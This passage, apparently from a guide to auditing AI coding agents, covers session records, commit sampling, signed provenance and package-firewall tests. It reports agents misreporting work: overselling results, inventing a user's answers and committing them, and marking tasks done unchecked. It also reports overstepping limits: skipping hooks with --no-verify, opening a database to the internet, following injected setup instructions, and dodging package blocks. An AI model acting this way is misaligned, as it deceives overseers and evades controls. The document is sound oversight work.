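If the session record is gone, a company may instead offer the commit message, the pull request description or a summary of the log. Agents often write all three, so they are claims about the session that need checking against the record.

In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe using Claude Code and Codex to add two test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through fusion equipment. They work in a field with strict record-keeping, and they kept the raw session logs with the code. They also had AI write summaries for human readers. Because they had both versions, they could see that the summaries "abbreviated or obscured" how the agents had actually made decisions. They don't report how often this happened,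 and two cases are too few for a rate.

A larger measurement covered 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. A language model read each session and compared what the agent told the user with the evidence in the tool outputs. A session counted as overselling if a reasonable user would have believed the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported. When the first model rated a case severe, a second model argued against that verdict and then decided whether to overturn it.

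The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. Those sessions aren't a random sample of professional work, and the models that judged them can make mistakes. The figure also leaves out milder cases, and misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements, so an auditor shouldn't conclude that the other 98.2% of summaries are accurate.

In one of the severe cases, a planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into a file of decisions and committed the file. An auditor who read only the commit would have seen what looked like a record of the user's decisions, and would have needed the session record to discover that the answers were empty.

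Less dramatic errors are more common. Leith used language models to split Claude's replies into factual claims and check each one against the software, and found that roughly one reply in four or five contained at least one error. Claude was more accurate when it reported or verified facts (94.3%) than when it proposed fixes (79.4%). Leith studied a single project, so the rates may differ on other projects.

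Commits also may not show errors that the agent corrected. In Leith's project, Claude's own tests caught a real error in 14.3% of the cases where it generated code. Claude fixed these errors before committing, so Leith could find them only in the session logs.

To-do lists need the same caution, because an item marked "completed" isn't evidence that anyone tested it. Khan and K S looked at 322 items that agents had marked as complete after editing files, and in 186 cases (57.8%) found no check between the edit and the completion. The rules they used to recognise checks can miss some. In a blind review of 30 coding episodes that the rules had labelled unverified, 25 were in fact unverified. An unchecked item may also still be correct.

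*Lore* (2026) proposes commit messages that preserve the constraints, rejected alternatives and instructions from a session, and contrasts this with Git AI, which keeps the raw transcript. A future developer may prefer the summary, but an auditor also needs the transcript, at least for the sampled commits, to check that the summary is accurate.

Storing raw logs in the repository is simple, but it can spread secrets. Khan and K S found text resembling credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions. It is usually safer to keep each log in restricted storage and put only its address and hash in the repository.

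Whatever the company stores, saving it shouldn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Bhave and colleagues found that agents overlooked written instructions in long sessions. They recommend adding the session log automatically with a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it creates a commit. A hook is more reliable than an instruction, but the `--no-verify` option skips it. In one of the 8,600 sessions, an agent used that option on its first attempt to commit, before any hook had blocked it. A required check on the code host is harder for the agent to avoid.

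### Proposals for tamper-evident records

Kainan and Hershman's proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, is a signed statement that the company keeps outside the repository. It would work as follows:

1. A collector saves the log of each session where the agent can't change it.
2. After the commit is made, the collector calculates a hash of each log.
3. It writes a statement that lists the commit, the addresses and hashes of the logs, the models and tools, and the person responsible.
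4. It signs the statement and stores it with the logs.
5. Before a merge or release, a separate system checks the signature and the hashes, and blocks the change if anything is missing.

The statement uses in-toto, a format for signed claims about software, so companies could check it with existing tools. An auditor could start with a commit, find its statement, retrieve the logs and recalculate their hashes to see whether any log has changed since the statement was signed.

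This is a vendor's design, and Kainan and Hershman don't report using it in practice. Their sample statement lists the same person as owner and reviewer, so an auditor has to read the values. A rule that only checks whether the reviewer field is filled in wouldn't establish an independent review. The fifth step can also fail, because GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so a faulty check could let a commit through with no evidence.

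SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, has a source track that covers how changes enter a repository. At its higher levels, the code host keeps an unbroken history of protected branches, issues statements about the controls that applied to each version, and requires a second person's review. Such a statement would be good evidence that a review rule applied to a particular commit, but it wouldn't identify the agent session that wrote the change.

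Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) addresses that earlier step with a draft specification (version 0.1.0) for a common format that records which code came from AI and which conversation produced it. Cognition (2026), another maker of coding agents, supports the specification and explains that each change can point to a conversation and a range of lines. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consulting firm's assessment, notes that the specification doesn't prescribe where companies store the traces.

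That choice largely determines how useful a trace is to an auditor. A sample record on the personal blog *git bla(i)me* links to a conversation file on the author's own computer, so the record can be valid even though nobody else can open the conversation. The author stores traces as Git notes, which attach extra text to a commit without changing it. Notes survive edits to the file but can be lost when the commit is rewritten. Git doesn't push them by default, and someone can alter a note without affecting the commit's signature.

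Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that would store file attribution and the full session record together. With a common format, auditors wouldn't have to learn a different log layout for each agent, but the contents would be no more reliable.

Khan and K S built a prototype that makes changes to a session's history easier to detect. Each entry *eᵢ* has a hash *hᵢ* that also depends on the previous one:

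*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The prototype detected a test change in the middle of a chain of 42,398 entries. But someone who controls the file could alter an entry and recalculate the later hashes. To detect this, the auditor can write down the latest hash at the start of the audit and check later that the chain still contains it. The prototype leaves out prompts and outputs for privacy, so the company would still need the original logs to show what a session was about.

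### What a valid signature cannot establish

In Kainan and Hershman's proposal, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since. They acknowledge that it doesn't show the statement is true or includes everything relevant.

Suppose three sessions contributed to the invoice fix, but the collector was off on the laptop where the third one ran. The signed statement lists only two sessions, both logs are present and both hashes match. To discover the third session, the auditor needs a source outside the statement. The company's log of traffic to the model vendor might show it, or the commit might contain 40 lines that can't be traced to either session log.

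A complete and accurate record can also describe a bad change. The agent might have stopped the crash by treating an empty due date as today's date, so that customers start receiving reminders for invoices that aren't due. Every signature would be valid, and the session record would show how the agent made the mistake. Someone would still have to read and test the change to find it.

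## Tracing a random sample of commits

A company may be able to trace one well-documented commit to the session that produced it, but not most of its other commits. To measure how often commits can be traced, the auditor draws a random sample and asks for the records behind each one. The auditor has to draw the sample because a company that picks its own examples will pick commits whose records it has already seen.

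The sample should come from all commits merged in the trailing period, including those with no sign of an agent. A missing marker is one of the faults the auditor is looking for, so a list of marked commits would leave out many of the most likely failures. In the mathematics project described earlier, where agents wrote everything, such a list would have omitted 72% of the commits. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) lists telling AI-generated code from human code among the top concerns of software professionals. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of thumb for finding agents' work from the traces it leaves on GitHub. An auditor can use these rules to help estimate how much agent work there is, but not to find commits that have no trace.

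### Building the list from the repository

The organisation's dashboard may leave out some branches or repositories, so the auditor builds the list of commits from a fresh copy of each repository. `START` below is the last commit on the main branch before the period, and `END` is the last commit within it. Both identifiers should come from the code host's records of merges and pushes.

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor $START $END && echo "history intact"
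git rev-list $START..$END | sort > population.txt
sha256sum population.txt
```

The second command lists every commit added to the branch between those two points, whatever its date. Filtering by date is less reliable because a developer may write a commit on 20 August and merge it on 3 September, and because the developer's machine supplies the date. If the first command doesn't print "history intact", someone has probably rewritten the branch, and the auditor needs the push records to find the commits that disappeared. The auditor repeats the process for every branch the company releases from, then removes duplicate commits.

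HUD, the US housing department, tells auditors to check that a population is complete before they sample it, for example by reconciling it with another source. For commits, the auditor adds up the commits that each merged pull request put on the branch, counting a squashed pull request as one commit, and compares the total with the number of commits Git lists for the branch. Any extra commits in Git's list reached the branch without a pull request and need an explanation.

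An auditor sampling from several repositories also has to decide whether they form one population. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, allows a single population if the controls in each place belong to one overall system. If each team sets its own rules, or the report needs a conclusion for each team, each team needs its own full sample.

### Fixing the draw

Once the list is final and the auditor has recorded its hash, the auditor picks a seed, a number that determines the whole draw. Rolling eight dice is good enough. The auditor then combines the seed with each commit identifier, hashes the result, sorts the hashes and takes the first 59 commits:

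```
while read c; do
  printf '%s %s\n' "$(printf '%s' "$SEED$c" | sha256sum | cut -c1-64)" "$c"
done < population.txt | sort | head -n 59
```

Anyone with the same list and seed will get the same 59 commits in the same order. The seed has to be chosen after the list is final, or someone could change the list to keep an awkward commit out of the sample. The auditor seals the seed in an envelope, which the organisation opens at the end to check the draw. Until then, the auditor requests the commits in small batches so that nobody has a week to reconstruct the records for the last one.

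Some sampled commits won't suit the test, such as a merge commit with no changes of its own. GAO allows a replacement in such cases and gives the example of a properly voided cheque in a test of payment approvals. The auditor uses the next commit in the sorted order as the replacement. But a commit with missing records stays in the sample, because replacing it would hide the problem.

### A separate sample of risky changes

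Fifty-nine random commits may include only two or three that could do serious damage, so the auditor adds a targeted sample. Elastic's *Detecting CI/CD pipeline abuse with LLM-augmented analysis*, from a company that sells security software, gives a useful list of files to search for:

- workflow definitions, pipeline settings and Makefiles, which control how the build runs
- package manifests and lockfiles, which determine the project's dependencies
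- Dockerfiles and the scripts that sign or deploy a release
- editor settings that can run commands, such as `.vscode/tasks.json`

The auditor should also include changes to files that grant permissions, such as cloud roles, code-owner lists and the agents' own settings. If the auditor uses a tool to help read the changes, a length limit may cause it to miss some of them. Elastic applies its limit to each file separately because, if the limit covered the whole change, an attacker could add a large harmless edit to push a malicious workflow edit past it.

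The auditor reports results for the targeted commits separately. These commits were chosen because they are riskier than average, so adding them to the random sample would distort the estimated failure rate.

### How many commits to draw

Suppose a share *p* of all merged commits is untraceable. One random commit is traceable with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* commits in a sample are traceable with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one untraceable commit is therefore

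1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For this chance to reach 95%, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Untraceable share | Commits needed for 95% | Chance that 25 commits include one | Chance that 59 commits include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 72% | 95% |
| 2% | 149 | 40% | 70% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% | 45% |

An auditor who successfully traces every commit in a random sample of 59 can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all commits are untraceable. With a sample of 25, the auditor would find no untraceable commits more than a quarter of the time even if 5% were untraceable. These figures assume a large population, but GAO notes that a smaller one makes little difference unless the sample exceeds about 10% of it.

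One exception in a sample of 59 commits gives a best estimate of 1.7%, but the upper 95% bound rises to about 7.8%, so the sample no longer supports a claim that the rate is below 5%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces an accountants' table, gives almost the same figure, 7.7%, for one exception in 60. An auditor who expects an isolated exception should plan a sample of 93 commits from the start, because one exception in 93 still leaves the upper bound just under 5%.

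### Sample sizes in audit practice

Financial auditors often use smaller samples. Wolters Kluwer, which serves auditors, says the traditional sample is 30 items for a control that operates at least daily, but criticises the idea that such a sample shows the control always worked. Linford & Company, which performs SOC 2 examinations, starts with 25. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of six large accounting firms, whose answers implied samples of 22 to 59. GAO uses 45 for control tests, and PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an example with 60.

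| Practice | Sample size | Upper 95% bound if there are no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Linford & Company, first stage | 25 | 11.3% |
| Wolters Kluwer, traditional guidance | 30 | 9.5% |
| Christensen and colleagues, range across firms | 22 to 59 | 12.7% to 5.0% |
| GAO, control tests | 45 | 6.4% |
| PCAOB, example | 60 | 4.9% |

GAO accepts 90% confidence for control tests because auditors also learn about controls in other ways. At that level, 45 items with no failures are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate. An auditor of coding agents has other evidence too, but little of it covers the link between a commit and its session, so 59 items, which give 95% confidence, are a better starting point.

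Enlarging a sample after a failure can make a faulty control more likely to pass. If Linford finds one failure among its first 25 items, it extends the sample to 40, and after a second failure to 60. After a third, it concludes that the control isn't working. If two failures at the same stage also count as failing the test, a control that fails 5% of the time will pass this procedure about 49% of the time, compared with 28% for a fixed sample of 25 with no failures allowed. GAO warns auditors not to add items and then judge the larger sample by the ordinary tables. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues rarely expands its samples because it expects to find more failures.

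### Why commits by people weaken the conclusion

A commit that a person wrote without an agent has no session to lose. If agents contributed to 40% of merged commits, a sample of 59 will include only about 24 that test the link to a session. Let *a* be the agents' share of commits and *p* the untraceable share of the agents' commits. The chance of finding at least one untraceable agent commit is then

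1 − (1 − *ap*)^*n*

With *a* = 0.4, *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, that chance is 70%. The auditor would have to draw about 148 commits to trace 59 agent commits.

The auditor doesn't know *a* beforehand, but can decide in advance to continue down the sorted list until they have found 59 agent commits. The stopping point then doesn't depend on how many commits fail, as it would if the auditor enlarged the sample after bad results.

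Unmarked commits make the count uncertain, so the auditor first asks the organisation to classify each sampled commit, then searches the session records for the changed lines. If the relevant laptop no longer exists and no other record shows where the changes came from, the commit belongs in a third group, "unknown".

### The trace and its pass conditions

The auditor starts with the commit and follows its links in both directions, noting the source of each record and the time it arrived.

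| Link | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Commit to pull request | The code host connects the commit to a merged pull request, or an approved emergency ticket explains its absence |
| Pull request to review | An uninvolved person approved the version that reached the branch |
| Commit to session | Successful edits in one or more session records account for the changed lines |
| Session to actions | The full record opens and includes the tool calls and approval decisions, with no gaps |
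| Session to person | A login or platform record identifies who started the session |
| Person to task | A ticket or instruction from before the agent's edits asks for this change |
| Commit to release | The build record contains the commit's identifier and the results of the required checks |

If a person wrote the commit, a search that finds no agent session replaces the session links. A commit the company hasn't released yet doesn't need the last link.

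The PCAOB advises treating controls as one procedure when they work only in combination. The links in a trace meet this condition because one failed link leaves the trace incomplete. The auditor therefore counts a commit with one or more failed links as a single exception and reports which links failed.

### The one-hour test

An organisation should also have to produce the records quickly. Wald (2026), in *As agentic development accelerates, workflow auditability becomes a bottleneck*, proposes giving a team one hour to produce a single bundle of records for the last agent-opened merge request that changed a dependency or an infrastructure file. The bundle must show the exact task, the state of the repository, the policy checks that ran at the time and the person responsible for the agent's action.

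Wald works for GitLab, which sells software for managing this process, and gives no evidence for choosing one hour over two. But a short limit separates organisations that can look up a record from those that have to reconstruct it from chat messages and memory. Wald describes a financial institution that couldn't show who had approved an agent's update to a payment service, or what instructions the agent had received.

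For an audit, the test should use commits from the random draw, because a team that knows the auditor will ask about its latest change can prepare that one bundle in advance. The bundle should also include the session record and the review. Producing 59 bundles one at a time, at an hour each, would take a team more than seven working days, so the auditor can time the first ten commits and allow two working days for each later batch.

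Wald also wants enough detail to rerun the task from the same inputs, but acknowledges that an agent may not produce the same output twice. An auditor should require the recorded inputs but not an identical result.

Keeping complete records of low-risk work can take more effort than it is worth. Wald describes a large company that spent several quarters building a recording system before it expanded its use of agents, while product teams bypassed the system to meet deadlines. Wald thinks the repository and build records are often enough for small, carefully reviewed tasks such as documentation. A company can reasonably set a lower standard for such changes, but it has to define which changes qualify before the sample is drawn, and the auditor should sample them separately.

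### A missing record or a failed control

| Grade | What the auditor found | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every link passed within the time limit | Pass |
| Late | Existing records passed, but arrived after the limit | Count separately as slow retrieval |
| Missing record | Nobody can show whether a control worked | Exception |
| Failed control | Records show that a control didn't work | Exception |

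Before grading a record as missing, the auditor looks for another source, such as the vendor's copy of a session. If there isn't one, PCAOB and GAO would normally treat the item as a failure when evaluating the sample. Otherwise, an organisation could improve its result by deleting records.

Whether a record is missing or a control failed still affects what the organisation does next. It may only need to keep its logs for longer if a record is missing, but it has to fix a failed control even if the logs are perfect. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. Similarly, a commit with no session record may be good code that a colleague read carefully.

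The auditor also asks why the record is missing. If the company lost it by wiping a laptop on schedule in October, that is a weakness in record-keeping, but a wipe the day after the audit notice gives the auditor reason to doubt the organisation's other records.

### Starting from sessions

An auditor who traces commits can't find agent work that never became a commit, and can miss unmarked work if the session record is hard to find. The PCAOB describes the same problem in accounting. An auditor who samples recorded sales won't find the unrecorded ones, and should start from shipping documents to find them. Similarly, an auditor of coding agents can draw random sessions and look for their commits.

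The list of sessions should come from a source that doesn't depend on commit markers, such as the company's log of traffic to model vendors. Dashboards may be incomplete. Lee (2026) points out in *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change* that GitLab's audit storage is off by default. (Lee's company is building a product for the same purpose.) Kosli, which sells compliance software, describes a tool called Entire that saves the transcript, prompts and session details on a separate Git branch each time someone commits. That branch is a convenient source of transcripts but a poor session list for this test, because it omits sessions that never led to a commit.

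For each session, the auditor lists the successful edits and searches for those lines in every commit merged up to the audit date, not only those from around the time of the session. There are four possible results:

- The work is in a commit with a correct marker.
- The work is in a commit without one.
- Nobody merged the work, perhaps because the developer only asked a question or abandoned the change.
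- The agent changed something outside the repository, such as a cloud setting or a database.

The second result is an exception if the company claims to mark all agent work. The fourth requires a different trace, from the session to the log of the system the agent changed.

### An invented audit from start to finish

The invoice company claims it can trace at least 95% of the commits merged into the payments team's four repositories during the trailing period from 1 September to 29 November 2026.

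The auditor samples from a population of 1,486 commits. The company's dashboard shows only 1,322 because it omits a release branch with the other 164. Merged pull requests account for 1,461 of the 1,486, and the remaining 25 are direct pushes. Sixteen of those match emergency tickets. Of the other nine, one is the agent's late-night push to `main`, and eight date from the weekend when an administrator had disabled the ruleset. The auditor keeps all 25 in the population and also examines those nine individually.

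The auditor rolls dice to set the random seed, seals the seed, and draws 59 commits, about 4% of the population. The auditor then draws another 20 from the 94 commits that changed files on the risk list.

In one example of a complete trace, a commit adds a currency code to printed invoices. The trailer in its commit message links to a saved log from the cloud agent, and the platform's audit log shows that Omar Haddad started the session. The ticket dates from the previous day, a colleague from another team approved the final version, and the build record contains the same commit identifier. The company produces all of these records in 22 minutes.

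**A trace broken by a squash.** The sample includes Dana Weiss's squashed fix for empty due dates. Its pull request leads to cloud session logs for three of the five original commits, but the records for the other two were on Dana's laptop, which the company wiped in October. The traffic log shows that a session ran that day but doesn't include its text. A colleague reviewed the final code, so the auditor grades the trace as a missing record.

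**Unmarked agent work.** A third commit names only a developer, Tom Reyes, so the company classifies it as human work. The auditor finds the commit's identifier in `git commit` output recorded in an agent session file on Tom's laptop. Tom had turned off the co-author lines that company policy requires and had run the agent in a forbidden no-prompt mode. The records are complete and show that two controls failed, which the auditor counts as one exception.

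The full sample gives these results:

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Agent work, complete trace | 29 |
| Agent work, late trace | 2 |
| Agent work, missing record | 2 |
| Agent work that the company had classified as human | 3 |
| Human work, with no agent session found | 21 |
| Unknown, because the records no longer exist | 2 |
| **Total** | **59** |

The sample contains seven exceptions, four from missing records and three from failed controls. The best estimate of the untraceable share is 11.9%, or about 176 of the 1,486 commits. The lower 95% bound is 5.7% and the upper bound is about 21%. Since even the lower bound is above 5%, the auditor can conclude that the company's claim is false for these repositories and this period.

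If the company found the four missing records in a backup and they passed, three exceptions would remain. The best estimate would be 5.1%, with an upper bound of nearly 13%. The sample would no longer show that the claim is false, but it still wouldn't support it. In either case, the auditor couldn't conclude that the untraceable commits contain bad code, or say anything about the company's other 81 repositories.

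The auditor then traces in the reverse direction, drawing 30 sessions from the traffic log and following each one to any code it produced. Six produced no merged code. Of the 23 that did, 19 led to marked commits and four (17%) to unmarked ones, so Tom's commit wasn't an isolated case.

In the remaining session, an agent used a cloud command to open the test database to the internet, and the database was still open when the auditor found the session. The agent never changed a file, so sampling commits could not have found this session.

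## Evidence that unwanted packages are blocked

A one-line change to a list of dependencies can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the company wrote. The auditor needs evidence that something checks this code before it runs, because a colleague who reviews the change afterwards may be too late.

### How an agent brings in outside code

An agent can add a package by writing its name and version into a manifest, the file that lists what a project needs, or by running a command such as `npm install`, which updates the manifest automatically. The package manager then downloads the package and everything it depends on from a registry, and usually records their exact versions and hashes in a lockfile. Some packages contain an install script that the package manager may run immediately, so third-party code can run with the agent's permissions before anyone has opened a pull request.

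GitHub workflows are an exception. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) points out that they have no install command. The agent writes the name of a ready-made "action" into a workflow file, and the build service fetches the action when the job runs, so the download doesn't pass through a package firewall on developers' laptops.

### Package names that models invent

One reason for a minimum package age is that attackers register package names that language models invent. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent these names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open-source models recommended didn't exist. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when the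 researchers reran a sample of 500 prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model ordinary questions.

Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same rate as the 2024 commercial models. All five models had 104 invented names in common. Few attackers seem to have exploited these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

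Churilov tested models that answered single questions, whereas an agent can look up a name in the registry before installing the package. The lookup catches a name that nobody has registered, but it no longer helps once an attacker registers that name, because the package then exists.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a test in which ten prompts asked a locally run model for fabricated packages by name. The model tried to install one of these packages and chose real alternatives for six. For the other three, it switched to a similar name that was also doubtful, so rejecting the requested name didn't always lead to a safe choice.

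### Wrong sources, vulnerable versions and forbidden licences

A package with the right name can still come from the wrong place. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) hid bad instructions in ordinary setup documents and gave the documents to nine combinations of agent and model. The agents usually corrected obvious misspellings. But when the documents pointed to an untrusted registry on the internet, three combinations refused it in every run and the other six never refused it.

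The same model could behave safely in one product but not in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot's command-line tool. A vendor's test of the model is therefore poor evidence about the agent a company uses. Newer models may do better, but their results would still depend on the product.

Bagmar and Saraf listed ten popular packages at versions with published flaws, and every combination installed them in all 270 runs. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the package. In a smaller test with one package, an explicit instruction to check versions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from two in ten to ten in ten, so without the instruction the model usually didn't use what it knew.

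Agents also choose vulnerable package versions in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that agents are worse at the same work.

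One cause is that models recall old version numbers from their training data. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and both models sometimes chose one because a newer release wouldn't work with the project.

A package's licence can create a legal risk, which needs a different check. Some open-source licences require a company that distributes a product to publish source code it would rather keep private. A firewall can read the licence listed with a package, but that entry may be missing or wrong, so the policy should define how to handle packages whose licence is unknown.

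### Where each control acts

| Control | Where it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Package firewall | Between the package manager and the public registry | Downloads by another route, and malware that nobody has reported |
| Approved list | Usually in the firewall | A bad new version of an approved package, if the list contains only names |
| Minimum age for new releases | In the firewall or the package manager | Malware that stays undetected for longer than the minimum |
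| Lockfile check | During an install or build | A bad version that the agent has just added to the lockfile |
| Disabled install scripts | On the machine, after the download | Malicious code that runs when the program uses the package |
| Limits on outgoing connections | On the machine or network | Data sent through a service that the company permits |

Minimum ages used to be rare. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 to keep builds from breaking when publishers withdrew new releases. In 2025 and 2026, npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, uv and Dependabot added similar features to slow the spread of malicious packages. A company may therefore set a minimum age in each developer's package manager but not in the firewall, in which case the auditor has to check individual machines.

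Firewalls also differ in what they block. Sharma and colleagues describe two products, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, that block packages listed in a malware database. Both allow outdated versions that are not in the database, so a company that relies on either one needs another control for vulnerable versions.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the project, explains that attackers stole the token Nx used to publish packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and published malicious versions of real Nx packages. An install script in those versions searched the machine for credentials, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. The attack was one of three that together compromised more than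 500 npm packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025).

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, reproduces the maintainers' timeline. The first malicious version appeared at 18:32 US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported it publicly at 20:30, and npm removed most of the affected versions at 22:44. Two smaller packages stayed up until 06:20 the next morning. From these times, it is possible to work out what each control would have done:

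| Control | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|
| Minimum age of one day | Yes, from the first request. Every malicious version was gone within 12 hours |
| Approved list of exact versions | Yes, from the first request, unless someone approved the new version that evening |
| Approved list of names | No, because the packages were genuine Nx packages |
| Disabled install scripts | Yes, at installation, though the malicious files would have stayed on the machine |
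| Existing lockfile | Only for installs that followed it |
| Firewall using OSV's malware entries | No. OSV's entry dates from 12:42 the next day, 14 hours after the main removal |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Probably not, because developers need GitHub and the script uploaded the data there |

A firewall with its own malware detection could have blocked the packages before OSV listed them, but one that relied on the first public report would still have let them through for two hours. The minimum age was the better control here because it didn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

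Lockfiles offered limited protection because some installs happened outside any project that used Nx. An Nx extension for the VS Code editor installed the latest version of Nx to check the version number, so opening the editor that evening could run the malicious script. The maintainers say AI agents can also install packages without a deliberate command. A control therefore has to cover the whole machine, including programs other than the agent.

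The malicious versions also lacked provenance, a signed record of which build produced a package. Recent genuine versions had it, and the difference helped the maintainers recognise the attack. But npm still accepted versions without provenance, so its absence could protect only users who checked for it.

The maintainers told companies that keep copies of public packages in internal registries to purge the malicious versions, because those copies could remain available after npm had deleted the originals. The auditor should ask how quickly the company can purge a package version and request the record of the last time it did so.

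### What to request

The auditor asks for four things:

- the package policy, with an export of the settings that enforce it and their change history
- the firewall's log of blocked requests for the trailing period, with the time, machine, package, version and rule
- every exception in force during that period, with its reason, approver and expiry date
- one blocked request followed from the agent's command to the firewall's refusal and the agent's next action

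The settings may show that some rules only warn. A log from a warning-only rule can look like a list of blocks, so the auditor should pick a few entries and confirm that the package never arrived.

The date library from the first invoice example is a suitable case for the fourth item. In these invented records, the session record shows an `npm install` command at 10:14:03. One second later, the firewall's log shows that it blocked the same package and version, requested from the same laptop, under the 30-day rule. The session record then shows the package manager's error, after which the agent searches the project and finds a date library that the company already uses.

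The auditor should choose the blocked request and preferably follow several, because agents don't always react well to a block. An agent could retry with a different registry address, install the package directly from its source repository, or copy the package's code into the project. Copying the code leaves no package for the firewall or lockfile to record.

An agent may also treat a genuine refusal as suspicious. YUL, a tool built by Sharma and colleagues, blocks outdated versions and tells the agent which release to use. DeepSeek treated this message as a possible manipulation attempt in nine of 30 GitHub workflow runs, and in two runs it never accepted the correction. The software running DeepSeek presented the message as an error without identifying its source. Claude Code identified the message as coming from a hook, and its model, Opus, followed it without treating it as suspicious.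 A firewall's refusal also normally reaches the agent as an error in a command's output, so companies should explain in the agent's standing instructions what a genuine refusal looks like and what to do next.

### Why zero blocks can mislead

If the log for 90 days is empty, either nobody requested a forbidden package or the requests bypassed the firewall. Suppose the policy forbids known-vulnerable versions and agents choose one in 2.46% of cases, the figure from Singla and colleagues. By the formula used for sampling commits, the chance of no such choice among 200 new or updated packages is (1 − 0.0246)^200, or about 0.7%, so an empty log would be suspicious. With 30 packages the chance is 47%, so an empty log would mean little. The calculation assumes that choices are independent and uses a rate from public projects, so it can only suggest where to look.

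Comparing the firewall's downloads with the lockfiles is much better evidence. The auditor extracts every package version that entered a lockfile during the period, extracts the successful downloads from the firewall's log, and puts both lists in the same format. The following command then prints the versions that are in the lockfiles but not in the log:

```
comm -23 <(sort -u lockfile.txt) <(sort -u firewall.txt)
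```

Some gaps are harmless. A lockfile can list variants of a package for operating systems that nobody at the company uses, and a machine may have taken a package from its local cache. To rule these out, the auditor has the company build the project on a clean machine with an empty cache, then compares again. If packages still arrive without appearing in the log, they are coming from somewhere else. npm's lockfile normally records the address of each download, so it may show where.

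The comparison can also reveal packages that passed through the firewall but aren't in any lockfile. These may be tools that an agent installed for one task, or packages it tried and removed, and their install scripts may still have run.

If a project has no lockfile, the auditor can use the list of dependencies that the build tool produces. For GitHub workflows, the auditor has to read the workflow files and check them against the company's restrictions on outside actions.

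### The blocked-package test

The auditor next asks for a package that the policy must refuse, from an agent session on a machine drawn at random. If the firewall's vendor or the registry provides an official test package, that is the safest choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Harmless package to request |
|---|---|
| Minimum age | An empty package that the auditor published that morning |
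| Approved list | A well-known package that isn't on the list |
| Known vulnerabilities | An old version of a well-known package, on a disposable machine |
| Licence | A well-known package with a forbidden licence |
| Malware | A harmless package that an administrator temporarily adds to the block list |

Auditors should never use real malware. The substitute in the last row shows that the firewall enforces its block list, but not that the list contains current threats. Where possible, auditors should download the package without installing it, in case the firewall lets it through.

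The test has five steps:

1. From a machine outside the company, confirm that the forbidden package is available. Otherwise, a refusal might only mean that the registry no longer has it.
2. From the agent session, request a permitted package that isn't in the local cache. It should arrive, and the firewall should log the download.
3. Request the forbidden package. The firewall should refuse it and log the refusal under the expected rule.
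4. Request the permitted package again, this time directly from the public registry's address. The network should refuse the connection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every package ecosystem in use, and everywhere that agents run, including the build pipeline and the vendor's cloud.

Step 4 uses a permitted package so that only the route can cause a refusal. Many firewalls depend on a setting that controls where the package manager sends requests, and an agent can override that setting with one command-line option. If the direct request succeeds, the firewall works only for agents that use the default setting.

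As in the ruleset test, the developer should run the command by hand if the agent declines. A blocked install in one ecosystem isn't evidence that installs are blocked in another, because each package manager has its own settings.

### An invented result with one ecosystem uncovered

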